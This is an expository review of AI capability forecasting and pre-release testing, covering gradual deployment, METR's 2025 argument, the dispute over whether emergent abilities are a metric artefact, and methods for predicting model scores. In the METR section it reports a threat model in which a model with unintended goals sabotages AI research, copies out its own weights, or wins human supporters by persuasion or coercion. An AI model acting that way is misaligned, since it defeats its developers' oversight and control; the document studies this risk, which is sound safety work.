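
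### The case for learning from gradual release

OpenAI drew a different conclusion from the limits of prediction. Its *Our approach to AI safety* (April 2023) stated that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". The company could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its technology, so it planned to release new systems gradually to a widening group of people and improve the safeguards as it learned. By running the models on its own computers, it could watch for misuse and respond.

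This view drew on OpenAI's experience of giving outside developers access to its models, which began in June 2020. Looking back on the first two years, OpenAI reported that misuse had often taken different forms from the ones it feared most, and that it could not have learned this without real-world deployment. Aleksander Madry, who worked on catastrophic risk at OpenAI, later told US senators that releasing successively more powerful systems with care let the company base its safeguards on the risks and misuse it observed.

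Anderljung and colleagues quoted a stronger remark that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made in February 2023. He said that a developer has to deploy a model to a million people before it discovers some of the things the model can do. Unlike OpenAI's statement, which was mainly about what people would do with a model, Amodei's was about the model's abilities. If he was right, no laboratory test can be complete, whenever the developer runs it.

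This argument has considerable merit. A company's few testers cannot think of everything that a large and varied public will try. A developer can also correct some mistakes easily if it begins with a small group of users and can withdraw the model. Shevlane and colleagues themselves expected safe deployment to be gradual, with developers collecting evidence from small-scale use before they widened access. OpenAI still supported release tests. It spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer between the end of training and public release, and called for regulation to ensure that companies carry out rigorous safety evaluations.

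But learning from release is safe only if the surprises are small enough to survive. OpenAI's later statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, makes this condition fairly explicit. OpenAI once expected AI to go suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world. Given that expectation, it made sense to treat existing systems with more caution than their apparent power called for, as the company did when it initially held back GPT-2. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and expects to learn from each one how to make the next one safe. The case for gradual release therefore depends heavily on whether progress is abrupt. If a new model can be far more dangerous than the last, experience with the last one is a poor guide, and the first users may discover the danger by causing harm.

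Gradual release also does little about harm that occurs before release. GPT-4's weights existed for more than six months before the public could use the model. Work on its answers during that time could reduce misuse by future customers, but it would not have stopped a thief. A company can consistently believe both that it has to learn from public use and that it has to protect its models long before release.

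### METR's restatement in 2025

In January 2025 METR returned to the subject in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, with an argument that did not involve sudden jumps. It described three kinds of harm that a release test does little or nothing to prevent. Thieves could take a model's weights or the company's methods for building such models. Employees could misuse a powerful model for ideological or practical reasons. A model with unintended goals could sabotage AI research, copy its own weights out of the company's computers, or win human supporters by persuasion or coercion, and METR thought this might happen even during training.

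The five-step argument relies on abilities being unpredictable, whereas METR's remedy relies on predicting them. METR asked companies to forecast the abilities of future models and to avoid building any they could not handle safely, and it cited recent work on forecasting in support. If abilities were unpredictable, this remedy would work badly. METR's case for acting before release would still stand, but companies would have to depend more on strong security and frequent tests. At a minimum, METR wanted companies to test for dangerous abilities before their staff used a model widely, and to improve internal monitoring.

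METR also pointed out that training is hard to undo. A company can end the risk from a model's use by withdrawing it from customers or stopping its own staff from using it. Halting training does not end the risk of theft, because the weights already exist.

METR was also concerned about secrecy. Companies often announce a model only when they release it, so the public may bear risks from models it has never heard of. For example, people who do not know that software can produce photorealistic pictures of any scene have less reason to distrust images, so they are easier to deceive. METR accepted that secrecy gives some protection against theft, and it did not ask companies to publish everything. It wanted them to disclose how they decide whether to build larger models and how they manage the risks of internal use. It also wanted stronger protection for employees who report that their company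 is breaking its own rules.

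## The claim that the jumps come from the choice of metric

The argument against relying on pre-release tests starts from the premise that some abilities appear abruptly as developers scale models up. In April 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, computer scientists at Stanford University, challenged that premise in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the jumps in the 2022 graphs came mainly from how researchers had scored the models. A metric is the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score, and the same outputs can show a sudden jump under one metric and gradual improvement under another. The paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Van Duijn and colleagues still rely on it in their 2026 textbook when they tell students that the suddenness is in dispute.

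Wei and colleagues had themselves warned in 2022 that all-or-nothing scoring of a long answer could make many small improvements look like a jump. They had also found that loss improved on six tasks while scores stayed near chance. But they thought scoring was at best part of the explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick an option. Schaeffer and colleagues expressed the idea as a formula and derived testable predictions from it.

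### From smooth loss to sudden success

Take a family of models whose loss falls smoothly as the number of parameters, N, grows. For illustration, Schaeffer and colleagues assume a simple power law, with c a positive constant and α negative:

loss(N) = (N / c)^α

Because loss is a negative logarithm, reversing it gives p, the probability that the model gives to the correct token:

p(N) = exp(−loss(N))

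As the loss falls towards zero, p rises smoothly towards 1. Most tasks, however, need more than one correct token. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and the metric awards a point only if every token is right, which researchers call exact match. If each token has the same chance of being right, independently of the others, then:

exact match ≈ p^L

The table works this out for an answer of five tokens.

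| Chance of each correct token (p) | Loss per token | Exact match | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.03% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 77% | 0.25 |

When p rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the model becomes more than twice as likely to get each token right, but its exact-match score goes up by only 3 percentage points. An equal increase in p, from 0.5 to 0.8, adds 30 points, although nothing special happens inside the model at 0.5. The flat stretch lasts longer with longer answers. On 20 tokens, exact match is about 1 percent when p is 0.8, 12 percent when it is 0.9 and 36 percent when it is 0.95.

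The last column of the table approximates what Schaeffer and colleagues call token edit distance, the number of tokens you would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's output into the right answer. It is roughly L × (1 − p), so it falls at a constant rate as p rises, with no flat stretch.

The assumption of independent tokens is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, and the error can be large. Suppose half of the problems are easy, with a p of 1, and half are hard, with a p of 0.6. The average p is 0.8, so the formula gives an exact-match score of 33 percent. The true score is about 54 percent, because the mistakes cluster in the hard problems. The formula shows how a smooth improvement can look sudden, but it is not accurate enough to calculate a real model's score.

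Multiple-choice grading, like exact match, can make smooth improvement look like a jump. It gives a point only if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option. On a question with two options, a model that raises the probability of the right answer from 20 to 49 percent still scores zero, but another two percentage points give it full marks. This was Schaeffer and colleagues' answer to the point about classification tasks, but it is less complete than their account of exact match. A benchmark score is an average over many questions, so if models start getting different questions right at different scales, the score rises gradually. It jumps only if they start getting many questions right at about the same scale, and the metric alone does not explain why that would happen.

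### Why a small test reads a low score as zero

The smallest difference that a test of n questions can register is 1/n, which Schaeffer and colleagues call its resolution. They compare this to estimating how often a coin lands heads. After one flip the estimate can only be 0 or 100 percent, and after two it can also be 50 percent.

A model that gets each token right with probability 0.3 will get a five-token answer exactly right about 0.24 percent of the time. On a test of 100 questions it will score zero nearly four times out of five, and a researcher who sees that zero will conclude that the model cannot do the task. On a test of 10,000 questions it would get about 24 right. A model with a per-token probability of 0.2 succeeds less than a seventh as often, but both models will usually score zero on the 100-question test.

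For some dangerous tasks, the difference between a success rate of zero and a success rate of 1 in 410 matters in itself. If a model with the higher rate can try to break into a computer system 400 times, and failed attempts have no consequences, it has about a 62 percent chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent.

Schaeffer and colleagues also attributed the apparent jumps to the small number of large models on each graph. Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, replied to this and other objections in a 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepted that with enough model sizes the curve would probably be smooth, because nobody expects one extra parameter to lift a model from 50 to 90 percent. He still thought the rise needed explaining, because nobody could have predicted it by extending the flat part of the curve.

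Other critics had blamed the jumps on the graphs' logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each equal step multiplies the model's size by the same factor. Wei redrew the arithmetic graph with a linear axis, and GPT-3's score still rose sharply between 7 and 13 billion parameters. But he defended the logarithmic scale because developers increase the size of their models by multiples. For example, each step up between PaLM's three versions multiplies the number of parameters by about eight.

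### GPT-3's arithmetic, scored again

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on the GPT-3 family, which outside researchers could query. They asked the models to multiply two-digit numbers and to add four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under exact match, scores on answers of four or five digits jumped with scale, as they had in the earlier studies. When the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved steadily with model size.

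Next they generated many more test questions and scored the answers by exact match again. Every model in the family, including the smallest, solved some of the problems and beat chance on both tasks. The small models had earlier scored zero partly because the tests had so few questions.

Answer length provided a more demanding check. If the formula is roughly right, each extra digit should shrink exact match by a constant factor and increase edit distance by about the same amount. Both predictions held approximately. This is better evidence than the smooth curves, because many explanations predict a smooth curve but far fewer predict how the score depends on length.

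However, only four sizes of model were available, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the next largest, so the results cannot show whether edit distance improved steadily between them or changed suddenly at some size in between. The graphs of emergence have the same weakness.

In their survey, Berti and colleagues object that the rescored curves are less regular than "smooth, predictable" suggests, particularly for the longer answers. They also note that Schaeffer and colleagues said the results matched their model qualitatively, but gave no error bounds or statistical test. Finally, they point out that the graph with more test data has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 10 to 100 percent takes up as much space as a rise from 0.1 to 1 percent, and they ask whether going from 10 to 100 percent is not a significant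 jump.

The jump does remain on an ordinary scale, but a logarithmic axis shows that the small models were getting better all along. GPT-3's arithmetic therefore fit the definition if "not present in smaller models" means a success rate too low to be useful, but not if it means a success rate of zero.

### Whether partial credit measures the right thing

Edit distance is an odd way to mark arithmetic because it ignores the size of the error. Berti and colleagues give the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. The answer 2724 is only one edit away from the correct one, but it is wrong by 7,000. In *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Quanta Magazine's report on the dispute, Koyejo described partial credit as measuring how well a model predicts the first digit, then the second, then the third. The article gives the example of 100 + 278, for which 376 seems a much better answer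 than −9.34. That is true, but edit distance would rate 878 as highly as 376, since each has one wrong digit.

Wei's main reply was that for many tasks only the exact answer is useful. Someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38. Perhaps 37 is closer than −2.591, but he thought giving it credit was unhelpful and any scheme for doing so would be arbitrary. Anderljung and colleagues made the same point in an appendix to their white paper, arguing that what matters about a self-driving car is how often it crashes. They concluded that the Stanford paper did not comprehensively disprove emergence.

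Miranda answered this sort of objection in the AIhub interview *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024). He said that teachers give students partial credit, and that nobody concludes that a student who once forgets to carry a digit cannot do mathematics. In his view, the choice of metric partly defines what people mean by an ability.

The two sides are largely answering different questions. Someone deciding whether a model is dangerous today needs to know how often it completes the dangerous task, since a nearly correct synthesis of a poison may be harmless. Exact match can measure this. It is poor at predicting whether the next model will be dangerous, because that requires a measure that improves before the first success. Wei agreed that a smoother measure would be very significant if it let researchers predict success on the exact task, but in 2023 he had seen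 no substantial evidence that it could.

### BIG-Bench and the LaMDA models

Schaeffer and colleagues wanted to know whether the pattern in GPT-3's arithmetic was general. They could not query most of the other models with claimed emergent abilities, so they analysed published results from BIG-Bench. Jumps should appear under any reasonable metric if they reflect changes in the model, but mostly under a few metrics if the choice of metric creates them.

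"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" applied BIG-Bench's own measure of emergence, breakthroughness, and found possible emergence under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. The abilities in Wei's hand-labelled list of emergent abilities appeared under only 4 metrics, and two of these, exact match and multiple-choice grading, accounted for more than 92 percent of them.

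These numbers depend on how BIG-Bench is put together. Several of the 39 metrics measure gender bias or other properties that aren't abilities. And if most tasks used exact match or multiple-choice grading, most jumps would appear under those two metrics whatever caused them. The 92 percent figure is strong evidence only to the extent that it exceeds the share of tasks graded with those metrics.

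Berti and colleagues also object to the cut-off. Schaeffer and colleagues counted a case as emergent only if its score, the gap between the best and worst models divided by the median step, was above 100. Berti and colleagues would also consider scores between 20 and 100. Their own example, a leap from 20 to 90 percent between neighbouring models, scores only 8.5, which is below even that range.

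Chance may account for some of the remaining cases. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics and 10 families of models. Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that among so many combinations, a few will show apparent jumps by luck alone. They put the total at about a million. Their figures multiply to only about 88,000, but the warning still holds. Wei conceded that some emergent abilities might be noise, but thought many others were solid.

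The analysis of metrics shows only a correlation, so Schaeffer and colleagues also rescored outputs of Google's LaMDA models, which BIG-Bench had made available. They chose tasks on which LaMDA's performance jumped under multiple-choice grading and scored them with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth, so lower is better. For a question with two options, it is the square of the difference between 1 and the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A model that gave the correct answer a probability of 40 percent scores 0.36, and one that gave it 60 percent scores 0.16. The jumps disappeared under this metric.

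That result has not held up well. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), of Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI, disputed it in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They imagined two models taking a test with four options per question, each correct equally often. One model always answers A with certainty, and the other always gives every option a probability of 25 percent. Neither has learned anything about the questions. With the squared errors summed over the four options, the first model has an average Brier score of 1.5 and the second has 0.75. A family of models could therefore improve smoothly from 1.5 to 0.75 just by becoming less overconfident.

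Du and colleagues then calculated what pure guessing would score on the four LaMDA tasks. The baseline was 0.25 for the two tasks with two options, 0.1875 for the task with four and 0.16 for the task with five. Only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing. The calculation assumes that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided each score by the number of options, which Du and colleagues inferred because the smallest model's score on one task would otherwise have been implausibly good. If they are right, the smooth curves mostly showed the smaller models approaching the level of guessing, and the ability to answer the questions still appeared only at the largest size. Berti and colleagues add that scores on one of the four tasks, on Swahili proverbs, had not jumped under multiple-choice grading.

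### Making jumps appear in vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to create jumps in image models by changing the metric. Researchers who work on these models had mostly used lenient metrics and had not reported sudden abilities. If a strict metric creates jumps, applying one to image models should produce them there too.

The researchers trained small networks called autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then invented a metric that counted only the images whose error fell below a fixed cut-off. With suitable cut-offs, the score stayed low over a range of sizes and then rose sharply, much like a published graph of emergence. They got similar curves from networks that classify handwritten digits and letters, by giving a network a point only when it classified every image in a group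 correctly. The score rose smoothly with one image per group, but appeared to jump with larger groups.

The researchers changed only the metric and the jump appeared, which Miranda compared to an intervention in an experiment. This proves that a metric can produce a jump without any sudden change in the models, but it doesn't prove that metrics produced the jumps in language models.

### Jumps that remain under smoother metrics

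A better test of the explanation is to look for jumps that survive a change of metric. The 2022 data from Wei and colleagues included some candidates. In one BIG-Bench task, the model has to convert words from the International Phonetic Alphabet, which records pronunciation, into ordinary spelling. In his reply, Wei pointed out that the loss curve for this task had a large kink that would have been hard to predict. He also plotted several BIG-Bench metrics that give partial credit, and performance rose sharply under those too, at the same scale as under exact match.

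Berti and colleagues cite these results, along with jumps in arithmetic, translation from French and knowledge of the periodic table, as evidence that some abilities are emergent under any metric. Some of this evidence is weak, because a metric can give partial credit and still penalize small errors heavily. Translation researchers often use BLEU, which compares short runs of words in the model's output with those in a human translation. It multiplies the match rates for single words, pairs, triples and runs of four, so if no run of four matches, the whole score is zero. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that BLEU can fall sharply when a model makes only slightly more mistakes. A jump in BLEU is therefore weak evidence against their explanation, unlike the kink in loss.

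Wei's other example was a set of tasks on which models get worse over several increases in scale and then suddenly get much better. The formula p^L cannot produce this pattern if p rises steadily, since a higher p always gives a higher score. The harshness of the metric therefore can't explain the decline, although it could still exaggerate the recovery.

The most systematic evidence comes from Du and colleagues, who plotted scores against loss instead of size. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They tested the checkpoints on 12 benchmarks in English and Chinese. Models with equal loss got about the same score, regardless of size.

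On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam (C-Eval), and sets of school mathematics problems in English and Chinese, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to rise. The team also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, on up to 500 billion tokens, which stayed close to chance on the same four benchmarks.

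Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the Brier score and the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and the threshold remained. The Brier score improved before the loss fell to 2.2, but it was no better than the 0.75 that a model gets by giving every option equal probability. The multiple-choice format does not seem to cause the threshold, since scores on a reading test with the same format rose from the beginning. Du and colleagues suspect that the four benchmarks are harder.

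They criticised another smooth measure on similar grounds. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* had found that, on almost all BIG-Bench tasks, models assign steadily higher probability to the correct answers as they train. But the wrong answers also became more probable, because the models were getting better at predicting that kind of text. The probabilities of right and wrong answers diverged only late in training. A model starts to answer correctly when it gives the right option a higher probability than the others, and we cannot tell when that happens from the probability of the right option alone.

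The disagreement with Schaeffer and colleagues is quite narrow. Both teams start from a loss that falls smoothly with scale. For Schaeffer and colleagues the bend comes afterwards, when researchers convert probabilities into scores. For Du and colleagues it lies in the relation between loss and skill, so that a model has no skill at a hard task until its loss falls below a threshold, η. With a scaling law of the form L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where N₀ and α are positive constants, this gives a threshold in size as well:

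N* = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Models smaller than N* perform at chance, and larger ones do better. The flat line and the rise that Wei and colleagues described can appear even if the loss doesn't jump.

This evidence supports a delayed start to improvement more than a sudden jump. Du and colleagues wrote that performance "gradually climbs" as the loss falls below the threshold, although Berti and colleagues describe it as improving abruptly at that point. Du and colleagues' figure of 2.2 cannot be applied to other models, because loss depends on the training data and on how the text is divided into tokens. They did not test very different architectures, and they warned that larger models might not have any further thresholds.

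Two later studies, which Berti and colleagues summarise, also found abrupt changes under continuous metrics. Gu and colleagues trained models on web pages mixed with invented biographies. Below a certain model size, or a certain share of biographies in the mixture, the models memorised almost none of the facts, and above it they learned them. The change was visible in the loss. Zhao and colleagues trained the same model many times from different random starting points. Near the scale where an ability appears, the runs split into those that had learned the task and those that had not, with few in between. As scale increased, a run's chance of learning the task rose smoothly. A graph with one model at each size can therefore show a jump or a steady rise, depending on which runs the researchers got.

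Schaeffer and colleagues had allowed for results like these in the final version of their paper, which discussed two theories on which some jumps are real. In the first, the scaling law itself has breaks. In the second, language consists of many separate small skills, and a network can't do a task that requires several of them until it is large enough to have learned them all. They wrote that some abilities could appear abruptly while others only seem to because of the metric.

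### What Schaeffer said about safety

The paper appeared a few weeks after more than 1,000 technology leaders called for a six-month pause in large AI experiments in an open letter that warned of a race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". In *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer said the mirage existed only because of the choice of metric. Artificial general intelligence might still have huge consequences, he said, "but if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

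This went further than the paper. Its experiments showed that, for a few known tasks, researchers could look back at finished models and find a metric on which progress had been smooth. Predicting an ability requires choosing the metric in advance, measuring small models with it and correctly extending the curve to a model that does not exist yet, which the paper did not attempt. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the paper did not explain how to predict which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when, and that in this sense the abilities were still unpredictable. Alex Tamkin, then at Anthropic, added that some jumps remained even with continuous metrics.

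The claim became more cautious over time. The April 2023 preprint of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* described the choice of metric as "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. The NeurIPS version called it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". Both versions stated that language models might still have emergent abilities. In a September 2024 podcast interview, Imbue's *Rylan Schaeffer, Stanford*, Schaeffer said that "the jury is definitely still out". He now concluded that anyone who wants to predict a model's capabilities has to consider how the model improves, which metric they use and how much test data they have. He went on to study why such predictions fail.

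### What a hidden slope is worth to a tester

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that an all-or-nothing metric can make steady progress look sudden, and that this happened with at least some of the best-known examples. A jump in an exact-match score is therefore not good evidence that the model itself improved suddenly. They did not show that the metric explains every jump, and the thresholds that Du and colleagues found are a good reason to think that it does not. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) goes a little further in Schaeffer and colleagues' favour, and describes apparent emergence as largely vanishing under continuous metrics.

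For a release test, whether a smooth curve exists matters less than whether anyone is measuring it. A cyberattack might take 20 steps, all of which have to succeed. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes the attack about once in 87 attempts. A developer who tries it on 50 such attacks and counts only complete successes has a better than even chance of seeing none, and may record that the model lacks the ability. If the next model gets each step right 95 percent of the time, it will complete the attack 36 percent of the time. A developer who had scored each step would have known that the first model was already at 80 percent and that a modest improvement would make complete successes much more frequent.

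Scoring the steps is harder in practice than in an example, because someone has to decide what the steps are, and a real attacker may have several routes to the same target or may recover from a mistake. Anderljung and colleagues argued that researchers often cannot tell beforehand which smooth measure will predict the result they care about. They asked whether a wrong answer in mathematics is better if it is numerically close or if it comes from a single wrong operation. For 17 × 3, for instance, 52 is one away from the right answer of 51, while 20 is what a model gets if it adds instead of multiplying. A forecaster who counts 52 as nearly right will draw a different curve from one who prefers 20, and may expect success at a different scale.

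A smooth curve can also be steep. In the five-token example, exact match rises from 3 to 59 percent as p goes from 0.5 to 0.9, and a developer could cover that distance between one model and the next. The developer would then see a harmless model followed by a capable one. The slope between them would have been visible only if someone had trained intermediate models, or tested checkpoints along the way, and scored them with a metric that gave partial credit.

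## How far abilities can be forecast before training

Researchers have tried to forecast a model's loss, its average score across many benchmarks, and its performance on specific tasks, such as breaking into a company's network, before the model is trained. They have forecast loss well, average scores fairly well, and performance on many specific tasks badly. The argument against relying on pre-release tests requires only that forecasts of specific dangerous abilities fail.

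### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two successful forecasts. In the first, staff predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. They fitted a scaling law to small models trained by the same methods with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results from the run. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the prediction.

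The second forecast concerned HumanEval, a benchmark in which models write short functions in the programming language Python. OpenAI's staff set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, judging by how smaller models had done. They then fitted this curve:

−(average of log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that solve a given problem, C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants. Suppose the left-hand side is 4 for a small model, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of about 2 percent, and halves with every tenfold increase in compute. After a thousandfold increase it is 0.5, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of about 61 percent. A forecaster who knows the curve can therefore predict even a very large rise in the pass rate.

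OpenAI based its forecasts on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and recorded the forecasts before GPT-4's training finished. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than forecast.

But the method only works for pass rates above zero, because zero has no logarithm. OpenAI included only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once, given many attempts. So OpenAI was forecasting how fast an existing ability would improve, which is easier than forecasting when a missing one will appear.

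The report also gives an example of a trend that reversed. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model judges whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, after a good bet has lost or a bad bet has won. Among smaller models, the larger ones did worse at this, but GPT-4 did much better, so extrapolating from the earlier scores would have wrongly predicted a further decline. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. It planned to register forecasts for a range of abilities before future large training runs, and hoped that other developers would do the same.

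### From loss to a score

Because loss is so predictable, many researchers forecast in two steps, predicting a model's loss from its compute and then its score from its loss. Du and colleagues' finding that models with equal loss score about the same supports the second step. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which this held even for models that differed in architecture or in how they divided text into tokens, as long as the pre-training data stayed the same. That condition is hard to meet in practice, because a developer that finds better data will want to use it.

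Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often the second step works. They checked whether scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study followed a straight line after a simple mathematical transformation of the loss. Scores did so on only 18 tasks (39 percent). On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, showed no trend, or were too noisy to classify.

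Small changes in set-up also mattered. Two research teams trained models on the same collection of web pages, but on a test called CommonsenseQA, one team's models improved along a smooth curve while the other's went up and down. The teams had used different numbers of answer choices, among other things. On a question-answering test, measuring the loss on computer code instead of web pages reversed which of two sets of training data looked better.

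The 39 percent figure is the share of tasks that fit one kind of curve, so a task whose scores follow an S-shape counts as a failure even if someone could have forecast it with a different formula. Lourie and colleagues also relied on only two projects, one of which used models with at most a billion parameters. In that project, scores on a reading test seemed to have no trend only because the models' losses were too similar. Lourie and colleagues describe the laws as unreliable under current practice and think better methods might help. For now, a developer with only small models often cannot tell whether a new task belongs with the 18 that fit the curve or the 28 that did not.

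Rylan Schaeffer argued in 2023 that many jumps in ability came from the choice of metric. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues looked for the point at which predictability is lost. They studied five model families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, following individual questions through the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a score.

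The calculation starts with the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer out of everything it could have written. On a benchmark of school science questions, the logarithm of this probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions. The scorer then compares the correct answer with the listed wrong answers, and after this step only about 40 percent of questions had a correlation that strong. Marking each answer as right or wrong reduced the share further.

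Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to forecast because it also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. It answers correctly if it gives each of the others 0.2, but wrongly if it gives one of them 0.6. We could therefore forecast the 0.4 perfectly and still not know whether the model would answer correctly.

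Wrong answers tend to become more probable along with the right one, as Du and colleagues had also pointed out, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that the amounts can vary by several orders of magnitude. These variations do not cancel out across many questions, and switching to the Brier score did not restore predictability. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested forecasting each wrong answer to each question separately, but did not claim to know whether this would work.

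This explanation applies best to multiple-choice tests of dangerous knowledge. Hacking does not involve choosing from a list of answers, so a forecast of hacking ability does not have to predict how likely a model is to choose each of three wrong ones. Such a forecast is difficult for other reasons, such as the number of different ways an attack can succeed.

### Forecasting an ability that small models lack

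An ability is hardest to forecast when every existing model does no better than chance on the task. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to forecast such abilities. When Snell and colleagues fine-tuned models on a task, the ability appeared in weaker models than it did with ordinary prompting, and fine-tuning on more examples made it appear in weaker models still.

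Like Du and colleagues, they assumed that ability begins at a threshold of loss, here called E. Once the loss, L, falls below it, the score rises in a straight line:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score from guessing and A is the slope. E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + c

The researchers fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data, fitted a curve to the results, and extended it down to the few examples a user would put in a prompt. The extended curve gives the loss at which an ordinary, prompted model should begin to succeed.

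They tried the method on four benchmarks on which larger public models were already known to succeed, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems. Using checkpoints from models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, they predicted the threshold to within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), and often more closely. In the best cases, they could predict it from models trained with a quarter of the compute that the ability required.

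An error of 0.1 may be small for models of this size but large for the leading ones. At the pace OpenAI's loss fell until early 2026, a drop of 0.1 would take more than four years, and at the faster pace since then it would take about eight months. The comparison is rough because the two losses are measured on different text.

Fine-tuning has two further drawbacks as a way to forecast dangerous abilities. Someone has to name the ability in advance and collect examples of it, and then train a model to perform it. Forecasting across a fourfold increase in compute is useful if a developer scales up in small steps, but not if the next model is ten times larger. Even so, Snell and colleagues showed that when prompted models score at chance, fine-tuning can still reveal differences between them that may serve as warning signs.

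*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, by Ruan (2024), avoided the cost of training new models by using the published results of about 100 public ones. Its central idea is that a few underlying abilities account for most of a model's scores, and that model families differ mainly in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities. Scores on a complex task then follow an S-shaped curve as these abilities grow.

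Ruan reported that several supposedly emergent abilities were predictable from small models in this way. Scores on simple benchmarks also precisely predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, meaning a model that takes a series of actions to reach a goal. This is one of the more encouraging results, since many dangerous tasks require an agent. But GPT-4 had been public for a year by then. Before training a model, a developer doesn't have its scores on simpler tests and would have to forecast those too.

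### Averages and the length of tasks

Forecasts of average ability avoid some of these difficulties, because a surprise on one task makes little difference to the total. Single benchmarks are poor for following progress over several years, since models soon go from failing nearly everything to getting nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that:

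score = σ(s × (A − D))

A is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, s sets how steeply scores rise, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent on it. On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65).

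To see how such a forecast can fail, Ho and colleagues extended the trend visible in September 2024. They chose that date because it came just before the first reasoning models, which were trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Even from this unfavourable starting date, the forecast only slightly underestimated the following year's progress.

The same formula shows why a good forecast of the average may not help much in predicting a particular ability. If two tasks have a steepness of 5 and lie one and two units beyond the best model, that model will succeed at the nearer task 0.7 percent of the time and at the further one 0.005 percent of the time. In 50 attempts at each, it will probably fail every time. But if models improve by 0.55 units a year, they will reach 50 percent on the nearer task in less than two years and on the further one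 in a little under four. Ho and colleagues suspect that their estimates for the newest and hardest benchmarks are somewhat too high, because few models have done well on them. If so, forecasts that use those estimates will predict success later than it happens.

A single number for overall ability also hides differences between companies' models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a software-engineering benchmark than expected from its overall ability, and several Claude models did worse than expected on a benchmark that involves images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern.

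AI progress had sped up by 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to earlier results and measuring its errors on later ones, mainly over the next six months. On three of four measures, the best forecasts came from fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models. The reasoning models had made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

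Several other accelerating curves fit the data nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise rate. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three measures that accelerated were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers make heavy use of reinforcement learning. A forecaster in early 2024 who expected all abilities to follow the old trend would have been right about only the fourth measure.

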